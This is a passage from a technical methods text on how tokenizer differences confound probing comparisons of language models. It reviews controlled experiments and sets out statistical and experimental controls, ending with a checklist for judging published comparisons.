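The most direct way to measure the tokenizer's effect is to train several models that are otherwise the same and probe all of them. Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček (2023), in *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling*, did this for Arabic, Chinese, English, Greek, Spanish and Turkish. They trained four models with the same architecture, a smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa with 150 million parameters, on the same text. Each tokenizer had 120,000 tokens:

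- Unigram: one tokenizer trained on all six languages with the Unigram algorithm.
- Byte-pair: one tokenizer trained on all six languages with byte-pair encoding.
- Separate: one Unigram tokenizer per language, with no tokens in common.
- Merged: single-language Unigram tokenizers that the researchers combined by averaging the tokens' probabilities and keeping the most likely ones.

They then froze the models and trained linear probes, using first-token pooling for word labels and mean pooling for whole sentences. The table gives F1 scores for the word-level tasks and accuracy for deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

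| Tokenizer | Part of speech | Names | Grammatical relations | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 57.1 | 62.8 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| Byte-pair | 68.9 | 70.4 | 58.7 | 53.3 |
| Separate | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.8 | 53.0 |
| Merged | 67.3 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 53.3 |

Changing the tokenizer moved the part-of-speech score by up to 12.1 points. If these had been models released by four developers, the gap would look like a large difference in grammatical knowledge. Chinese contributes a lot to the gap, with scores of 29.3 for Unigram and 62.2 for byte-pair encoding. Without Chinese, the average gap between the best and worst tokenizer is 8.3 points. A second experiment with 20 languages gave a similar result, with scores of 54.0 for Unigram and 67.3 for byte-pair encoding.

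The experiment doesn't separate the tokenizer's effect on the model from its effect on pooling. The Unigram model may have learned less about parts of speech, or the information may be in tokens that first-token pooling ignores. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that their Unigram tokenizer produced more short pieces and suffixes than byte-pair encoding did, which could lead to either outcome. Running the same probes with last-token and mean pooling would help distinguish these explanations.

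The small differences in the last column could come from the change in task or the change in pooling rule, so they don't show that tokenizers matter for words but not for sentences. The tokenizer still affected accuracy in another test with mean pooling, in which Limisiewicz and colleagues matched sentences with their translations by the similarity of their vectors. Accuracy ranged from 15.4% with the separate tokenizers to 27.1% with the merged one.

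They trained the probes with five random seeds, and the scores barely varied. But they trained only one language model per tokenizer in each experiment. Another training run with the same tokenizer might have produced somewhat different vectors, and repeating the probe training cannot measure that variation. The variation would probably have to be unusually large to explain a 12-point gap, but it could explain the one- or two-point differences among the other three tokenizers.

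### mT5 and ByT5

A comparison of two larger models, mT5 and ByT5, comes close to the same design. mT5's tokens are words and parts of words, while ByT5's are bytes. Google trained both on the same text in about 100 languages, with the same general architecture and objective of filling in missing stretches of text. Dang and colleagues probed the base versions on 43 grammatical tasks in 17 languages, using the last hidden layer's representation of each word's last token.

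mT5 and ByT5 had similar average scores, 82.57% and 82.86%, but the gaps in individual languages were much larger. In Turkish, mT5 scored 94.78% to ByT5's 83.69%, while in Hindi, ByT5 scored 87.50% to mT5's 67.83%. Dang and colleagues conclude that the better kind of tokenizer depends on the language.

The results for individual tasks support this conclusion less well. The table also includes fastText, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context.

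| Task | Number of classes | mT5 | ByT5 | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi case | 2 | 13.00 | 81.58 | 63.49 |
| Hindi gender | 2 | 95.50 | 90.74 | 49.00 |
| Hindi number | 2 | 95.00 | 90.95 | 61.57 |
| Turkish case | 7 | 95.57 | 72.88 | 61.57 |
| Turkish number | 2 | 94.00 | 89.32 | 94.99 |
| Russian gender | 3 | 8.46 | 82.98 | 50.74 |
| Russian tense | 3 | 92.54 | 9.59 | 92.03 |

ByT5's lead in Hindi comes entirely from case, while mT5 is ahead on gender and number. The 13% accuracy on Hindi case is far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two classes, and swapping the two answers would raise it to 87%. This looks more like a fault in the experiment, such as mismatched labels, than a failure to encode case. ByT5's score on Russian tense is just as suspicious, because fastText reached 92% on the same task.

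In six of the 43 tasks, at least one of the two models scored worse than random guessing among the classes. Without those tasks, the averages would be 89.7% for mT5 and 86.7% for ByT5. Excluding results after seeing them is not a fair way to choose a winner, but it shows that a few doubtful tasks can determine which model has the higher average. The published averages are also slightly inconsistent with the individual results, which give ByT5 an average of 82.26% overall, below mT5's, and 81.10% on Turkish. Dang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so there are no repeated runs to show which figures are reliable.

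The Turkish gap is more convincing because mT5 leads in both tasks and neither score is below chance. The 22.7-point gap in Turkish case is also well beyond the sampling error for 200 test words. One possible reason for it is that mT5's last token can contain a whole case ending, whereas ByT5's contains a single byte. But Basque and Estonian also express case with endings, and the two models scored within about 1.3 points of each other in those languages. If single bytes were the main problem, ByT5 should have scored badly there too.

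Comparing ByT5 with mT5 does not completely isolate the effect of the tokenizer either. ByT5's encoder has three times as many layers as its decoder, a design Google chose so that the model could process long sequences of bytes. The last layer is therefore not at an equivalent point in both models. Dang and colleagues found that ByT5's accuracy rose considerably after the input embeddings, while mT5's started higher and rose less. A researcher who compared only early layers would probably conclude that mT5 was much better at grammar.

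In an appendix, Dang and colleagues compare pooling rules.

| Rule | mT5 | ByT5 | ByT5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 82.57 | 82.86 | 0.29 |
| Mean | 75.28 | 76.40 | 1.12 |

Mean pooling lowered both scores by about seven points but changed the gap between the models by less than one point. ByT5 lost slightly less, even though it splits words into more tokens and so should lose more if averaging dilutes the evidence from a word's ending. The dilution may be weaker than the simple calculation for linear probes suggests, or ByT5 may spread information over more of a word's bytes. The appendix gives only overall averages, so opposite effects in different languages could also have cancelled out.

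### Controlled experiments on behaviour

Larger experiments have isolated the tokenizer more carefully, but they measure model behavior, not what probes can read from activations. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the 14 *TokSuite* models, which have about one billion parameters each, excluding the token vectors. The models have different tokenizers but the same architecture, sources of training text and number of training steps. Any token shared by two tokenizers also started training with the same vector in both models.

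The researchers gave the models simple multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. They then changed the text in ways that affect tokenization, for example with typing errors or missing accents, and measured the loss of accuracy:

relative drop = (original accuracy − new accuracy) / original accuracy

The average drop was 17% with TokenMonster, an unusual tokenizer with a 32,000-token vocabulary trained only on English text, and between 22% and 27% with the other 13 tokenizers. Neither fertility (the average number of tokens per word) nor vocabulary size explained the differences, which suggests that matching two models on fertility may not make them comparable in other respects.

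Altıntaş and colleagues also trained models of three sizes with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. The average drop on altered text was 26% at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters and 22% at 7 billion. That the effect was fairly stable across sizes is some reassurance for comparisons within a suite, although probe results could still depend on size in ways that answers to multiple-choice questions don't reveal.

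Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. In their main comparison, every model had 1.27 billion parameters and trained on 9.2 billion tokens from the same collection of text. They measured performance in 31 languages with bits per byte, for which lower values are better:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes in the text

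P(text) is the probability the model gives to the whole text. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens avoids favoring models whose tokenizers split text more finely.

In every language, performance varied more between tokenizers than between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The best tokenizer also depended on the language, and 16 of the 54 tokenizers came first in at least one. Meister and colleagues compared tokenizer rankings between pairs of languages using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.418, which means that, ignoring ties, two languages agreed on the better of two tokenizers about 71% of the time.

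Tokenizer choice mattered more for languages with a smaller share of the training text, with a correlation of −0.52 between that share and the variation in performance. If probes follow the same pattern, a probe comparison in English may underestimate the problem for a language such as Finnish. Meister and colleagues' results don't show whether probes do, because the performance measure, bits per byte, involves neither label alignment nor pooling.

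Seo and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in Korean, and the result depended on the measure. They continued training two versions of TinyLlama on mostly Korean text, one with its original tokenizer and one with additional Korean tokens. The original tokenizer gave higher accuracy in predicting missing text, contrary to what the researchers expected. In the harder tests with Korean characters and words, however, the extended tokenizer gave lower cross-entropy, meaning the model assigned more probability to the right answer. The additional tokens had no earlier training, so the experiment partly compared old tokens with new ones.

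No published study seems to have probed the *TokSuite* models or the models with 54 tokenizers. Both sets of models are public, so researchers could run the same word-level probes on all of them with several pooling rules. Since the models within each set have the same architecture and vector length, the results would show how much the choice of tokenizer can change probe scores.

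## Controls for a comparison across tokenizers

Researchers who compare released models usually cannot retrain them with a common tokenizer, so they have to control for differences in tokenization when they choose the test words, run the probes and analyse the results. Every control has drawbacks, and some can create a false gap between two models.

### Keeping only words that are whole in every model

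The most direct control is to use only words that every tokenizer represents with one token. Within each model, all the common pooling rules then give the same vector for a word, and the model doesn't have to combine information from several tokens to represent it. The filter should apply to the probe's training words too. Otherwise one model's probe may be trained mostly on split words and then tested only on whole ones.

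Researchers need to check how tokenizers split each word as it appears in a sentence. Tokenizers encode a word together with the space before it, and the same word without the space may be two tokens. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), whose tasks involve rules for replacing words, therefore put a space before each candidate word.

Keeping only single-token words discards most of a language's vocabulary. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* started with 338,850 English words and found about 28,000 that are single tokens for Gemma 2 2B, but only about 7,500 for the GPT-2 family. Common words are more likely to be single tokens. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared what different models predict after reading the same token twice. He began with 4,090 strings, mostly frequent words with and without a preceding space. Of these, 3,471 were single tokens in all of his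 first twelve models, and 3,355 remained when he extended the comparison to nineteen.

However, adding one model with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens for a non-Latin script reduced the 3,471 shared strings to 152. The first twelve models had so many strings in common because eleven of them used the vocabulary of GPT-2 or GPT-NeoX. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that the vocabularies of OLMo 2 and Llama 3 are both based on the one used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, the overlap between tokenizers often exceeded 60%, but the original English BERT shared less than 16% of its tokens with any other group. The size of the word list therefore depends heavily on which models a study includes.

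Restricting a comparison to words that neither tokenizer splits may leave almost no data for a probe of word endings. Ács and colleagues found 51 such test words, an average of fewer than four per grammatical task.

The remaining words may also make the models look more alike than they are. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about which words are similar when the words are common. Removing rare words from the comparison would hide any real difference in how two models represent them.

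There are two ways to keep more words. Vera Zúñiga suggests a separate list for each pair of models, though he did not try it. The results might not form a ranking, because model A could beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, each on different words. *Instruction Capacity* proposes a separate list for each model, with results averaged over random sets of words. This may work for tasks where any word will do. In a probe comparison, averaging removes chance differences between samples, but one model's list could still contain rarer words or different grammatical forms than another's.

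### Reporting scores by number of tokens

A researcher can keep all the words and report accuracy separately for those the tokenizer leaves whole and those it splits. The following example uses the split rates of mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa in Finnish, but the accuracies are invented.

| Model | Words split | Accuracy on whole words | Accuracy on split words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67.3% | 95% | 75% | 81.5% |
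| B | 53.0% | 95% | 75% | 84.4% |

Model B leads by 2.9 points only because its tokenizer splits fewer words. Standardization removes this difference by giving both models the same mix of words:

standardized score = Σₖ Wₖ aₖ

Here aₖ is a model's accuracy on words with k tokens, and Wₖ is a weight that is the same for every model. If the researcher uses just two groups and weights them by the average split rate, 60.15%, both models score 83.0%.

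This works in the example because the accuracies are equal in each group. But the groups contain different words for each model, which can make standardization misleading. Suppose splitting has no effect and both probes are equally accurate on every kind of word. The shares in the next table match the Finnish split rates, but the rest is invented.

| Words | Share | Accuracy, model A | Accuracy, model B |
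|---|---|---|---|
| Whole in both models | 29.7% | 98% | 98% |
| Split only in A | 17.3% | 90% | 90% |
| Split only in B | 3.0% | 90% | 90% |
| Split in both models | 50.0% | 70% | 70% |

The probes for models A and B both have an overall accuracy of 82.4%. But if the researcher sorts the words by each model's own tokenizer, A appears to be better on both whole words (97.3% to 95.1%) and split words (75.1% to 71.1%). This happens because the words that only A splits are moderately difficult, so they raise A's average on split words and lower B's average on whole words. Standardizing these figures gives 84.0% for A and 80.7% for B, a gap of 3.3 points even though the probes are equally good.

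The four-way table avoids this error because each row compares the models on the same words. It can also separate the effect of splitting from the difference between the models. Let d be A's lead when neither model splits a word, and p the accuracy that either model loses by splitting it. Then

A's lead on words split only in A = d − p

A's lead on words split only in B = d + p

Half the sum of the two leads is d, and half their difference is p. This assumes that splitting a word lowers probe performance by the same amount for both models, and by a similar amount in both groups of words. The first row of the table provides a check, since A's lead there should also be about d.

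Some groups in the four-way table may be very small. Based on figures from Ács and colleagues, mBERT's tokenizer alone split only about 100 of their 2,800 test words across all 14 tasks, and XLM-RoBERTa's alone split about 60. A researcher who uses the table should therefore select test words to fill these groups instead of sampling at random.

### Token identity and untrained models

To measure how well the tokens predict the label without the knowledge that the probe is meant to detect, the researcher can train a baseline classifier on token identities alone, using the same training and test words as the probe. For last-token pooling, this can be the lookup table described earlier, which predicts the most common label for each last token. For mean pooling, the classifier should take all of the word's tokens as input.

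Probing the input embeddings with the same pooling rule is a convenient alternative, because the researcher usually has those vectors already. It is a slightly different baseline. Tokens with similar uses often have similar input embeddings, so a probe can do well on a token that never appeared in its training data.

Subtracting the baseline from the probe's score ranks models unfairly because a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. Suppose model A's probe scores 95% over a baseline of 90%, and model B's scores 90% over a baseline of 50%. B gains 40 points and A gains 5, but A could have gained at most 10. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain gives 50% for A and 80% for B. These figures are still hard to interpret because the errors that remain after a strong baseline may be the most difficult ones. It is better to report both the score and the baseline for each model,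 and to test separately on words the baseline gets wrong. In a Finnish case task, these could include "kissa" (cat), which is nominative but ends in -ssa, like the inessive case.

An untrained model with the same architecture and tokenizer shows how well a probe can do before the network has learned anything. Pythia's checkpoint from the first training step is nearly such a model. For most other models, the researcher has to randomize the weights, preferably several times, because one random network may be unusually good or bad.

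*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) shows how strong an untrained baseline can be. The paper probes ELMo, an early language model that builds one vector per word from its characters, so no token pooling was needed. A linear probe for English parts of speech reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on the output of an untrained network that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

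### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the probe used different information in the two cases. To test this, they built a control task that assigns random labels to words, like the one Li and Subramani used on checkpoints. They drew the labels with the same overall frequencies as the real parts of speech. The table gives the percent accuracy on the real and control tasks, and the selectivity, which is the difference between the two.

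| Vectors | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The second layer was the hardest to memorise words from, so its probe probably relied more on what the model had learned about context. Selectivity also depends on the probe. On the first layer, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

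The control task needs to be changed before it can be used to compare probes across tokenizers. A probe can memorise a word's random label only if the word occurs in the training data. In a dataset like that of Ács and colleagues, where no target word appears in both the training and test sets, every probe would score at chance on the random labels. Selectivity would then give no more information than accuracy.

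When words recur, splitting can affect selectivity directly. Suppose a probe reads the last token in an early layer, and many words end in the token "ssa". The probe cannot tell these words apart, so it does badly on the random labels and its selectivity goes up. A model whose tokenizer keeps the words whole would have lower selectivity, even if both models had learned the same grammar.

One solution is to assign the random labels according to the property the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this with probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning are useful when researchers copy them into another run. Early states were useful more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave all states at the same position one random label. Another shuffled the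 real labels among the states at each position. The probes beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

One control is to give each final token a random label, so that every word ending in the token "ssa" has the same label, and train the probe to predict these labels. Its accuracy measures how well it can memorise tokens. Another control is to shuffle the real labels among words with the same number of tokens. The probe's accuracy on the shuffled labels measures how much it can gain from the token count. Neither control appears to be standard in published comparisons.

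Researchers also disagree about control tasks in general. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible classifier only memorises. The paper instead proposes control functions, which change the vectors rather than the labels.

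*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found conflicting evidence about the selectivity of a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the study, but a different test suggested that it was the most selective. High accuracy on random labels is therefore not always due to the probe alone, since the model's own ability to identify words can contribute.

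*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes another measure, the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the vectors. Labels that are easy to learn take fewer bits. The method does not require tuning the probe for selectivity, but the tokenizer confound remains. If a case ending has its own token, a probe can learn the label quickly and the description will be short.

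### Trying several pooling rules

Ács and colleagues recommend first-token pooling, last-token pooling and a learned rule, either attention or an LSTM. In a left-to-right model, first-token pooling mainly measures how much the beginning of a word and the preceding text reveal, so replacing it with mean pooling is more useful.

The extra probes take little compute once the researcher has stored the activations. Ács and colleagues ran about 14,000 experiments in seven days of GPU time, or about 43 seconds each.

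If one model leads under every reasonable pooling rule, the choice of rule does not affect which model leads, although it may affect the size of the lead. On German noun gender, XLM-RoBERTa led mBERT under all nine rules, but its lead ranged from 0.7 points with first-token pooling to 10.1 with the LSTM. On Czech adjective gender, the leader changed with the rule and no lead exceeded 3.6 points, so the data do not support a ranking.

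Confounds can remain even when the pooling rules agree, because a suffix token that reveals the label can help last-token, mean and attention pooling alike. Picking the best of nine test scores for each model would also favour the model with the luckiest result.

### Probing every layer

At a matched layer, one model can have already combined a word's tokens into a single representation while another has not, as happened with Llama 2 and OPT. Probing every layer shows whether a gap between the models' probe results persists or disappears a few layers later. Researchers can then compare the results across all layers, or compare each model's best layer.

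Reporting the score of each model's best layer favours deeper models when the same data are used to choose the layer and to score it. Suppose every layer has the same true accuracy and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 12 layers will then score about 3.3 points too high on average, and the best of 48 about 4.5 points too high. In practice, errors in neighbouring layers are correlated, so the bias is smaller. Researchers can remove it by choosing the layer on development data and reporting that layer's score on the test set.

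The gap between first-token and last-token pooling shrinks in higher layers, so the best layer for one pooling rule may not be the best for another. The layer sweep should therefore include each pooling rule. It should also include the baselines, because ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy but its second layer had higher selectivity.

### Paired tests and repeated runs

Both probes label the same words, so a paired test should compare their answers word by word. Let b be the number of words that only A gets right, c the number that only B gets right, and n the total. Then

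gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Suppose that A gets 186 of 200 words right and B gets 176, with b = 14 words that only A gets right and c = 4 that only B gets right. The gap is 5 points with a standard error of 2.1. The formula for independent samples, which ignores the pairing, would give 2.9. An exact test on the 18 words where the probes disagree gives a p-value of about 0.03, so a difference this large would be rare if the probes were equally accurate and differed only by chance in which words they got right.

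Retraining the probe with new random weights can also change the result. In the grammatical tasks of Ács and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 6 points. At that level, an average of three runs has a standard error of about 3.5 points for each model and 4.9 points for the gap between two models. More probe runs would reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty from having only one training run of each language model.

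If a gap is no longer statistically significant after a control is applied, that does not show that the gap is zero, or even that it shrank, so it does not show that the control explains the gap. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, criticise a study by Arnett and Bergen for this inference. Arnett and Bergen asked why language models do worse in languages that build words from many separate endings. After an adjustment for dataset size, the remaining gap had a p-value of 0.077, and they concluded that it had disappeared.

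The correct test is whether the gap between models changes with the pooling method. Suppose model A leads by 5 points with first-token pooling and by 4 with last-token pooling, each with a standard error of 2.4. The first lead is significant at the 5% level and the second is not, but they differ by only one point. If the two results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be 3.4 points. Pairing the answers word by word would probably reduce this error.

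Poelman and colleagues identify two other mistakes that are easy to make with probes:

- Running many tests without a correction. Comparing two models on 14 tasks with nine pooling rules takes 126 tests, and about six of them would be significant at the 5% level even if the models were equal. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0004 here.
- Counting the same measurement more than once. Arnett and Bergen's analysis contained each measurement three times, which multiplies the test statistic by about √3. A researcher who copies word labels to tokens and treats every token as an independent example does something similar.

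### Regression

Regression can adjust for several factors at once. A simple version predicts whether model j's probe gets word i right:

cᵢⱼ = aⱼ + β mᵢⱼ + γ fᵢ + error

Here cᵢⱼ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, mᵢⱼ is the number of tokens the word has in model j, and fᵢ is the logarithm of its frequency. The difference between the two values of aⱼ is the gap between the models after the adjustment.

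With two models, subtracting one equation from the other gives

cᵢA − cᵢB = (aA − aB) + β (mᵢA − mᵢB) + error

Because both models labelled the same word, the frequency term drops out, along with any other property of the word that affects both probes equally, such as its length. This method generalizes the four-way table and has the same weakness, because it can estimate the effect of splitting only from words that the two tokenizers split into different numbers of tokens. It also assumes that frequency matters equally for both models, which may be wrong if one of them trained on much more Finnish.

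Poelman and colleagues show how such a regression can mislead, using an example from Arnett and Bergen. Arnett and Bergen used token count, word length and language type to predict how well a tokenizer's cuts match the boundaries between stems and endings, with one data point for each of 23,952 words. The whole model explained only about 2% of the variation, but token count and word length were both highly significant (p < 0.001) because even a tiny effect is significant with so many words.

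The estimated direction of the effects was unreliable too. Most words had few tokens, so the regression had little data on words with many. Token count also had a correlation of about 0.77 with average word length, which makes their effects hard to separate. The same problems would arise in a regression on probe results.

A factor can be important even when a straight line fits the data poorly. Poelman and colleagues generated numbers X between about −1 and 1 and set Y = X². A straight line explained only 2% of the variation in Y, even though X determines Y completely. A straight line could also fit poorly if a probe's accuracy fell sharply between one token and two and then stayed level. Treating one, two, three, and four or more tokens as separate categories avoids assuming a straight line.

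Regression works better when researchers control how the models differ. Meister trained models that differed only in their tokenizers and used regression to separate the effects of the tokenizers' properties. With two released models, the gap in probe results after adjusting for token counts still includes the effects of differences in training text and architecture, as well as every tokenizer effect not captured by token counts.

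### What to check in a published comparison

A reader can use the following list to judge a probe comparison across tokenizers:

1. The exact model versions and tokenizers, and whether the token sequences for the test sentences are identical.
2. The share of words that each tokenizer splits and the average number of tokens per word, measured on the test words instead of general text.
3. The alignment procedure, and the share of words it dropped for each model and label. Poelman and colleagues found that one of Arnett and Bergen's analyses covered 53 languages instead of the reported 63, because the software had silently removed missing values.
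4. The pooling rule, with results for at least two others.
5. Scores for every layer, or an explanation of how the researchers chose the layer without using the test set.
6. Accuracy on words that are whole in both models, split in both, and split in only one, with the number of words in each group.
7. The score of a token-identity or input-embedding baseline for each model, and preferably of an untrained model.
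8. The size and settings of each probe, and whether the training and test sets share words or tokens.
9. A paired estimate of the gap with its uncertainty, the number of training runs, and the number of comparisons the researchers made.
10. Results for each language and task, because an average can come mostly from one of them.

If the researchers publish each probe's answer for every test word, readers can calculate the sixth and ninth items without running the models again. They need only the tokenizers, which are usually public for open models.
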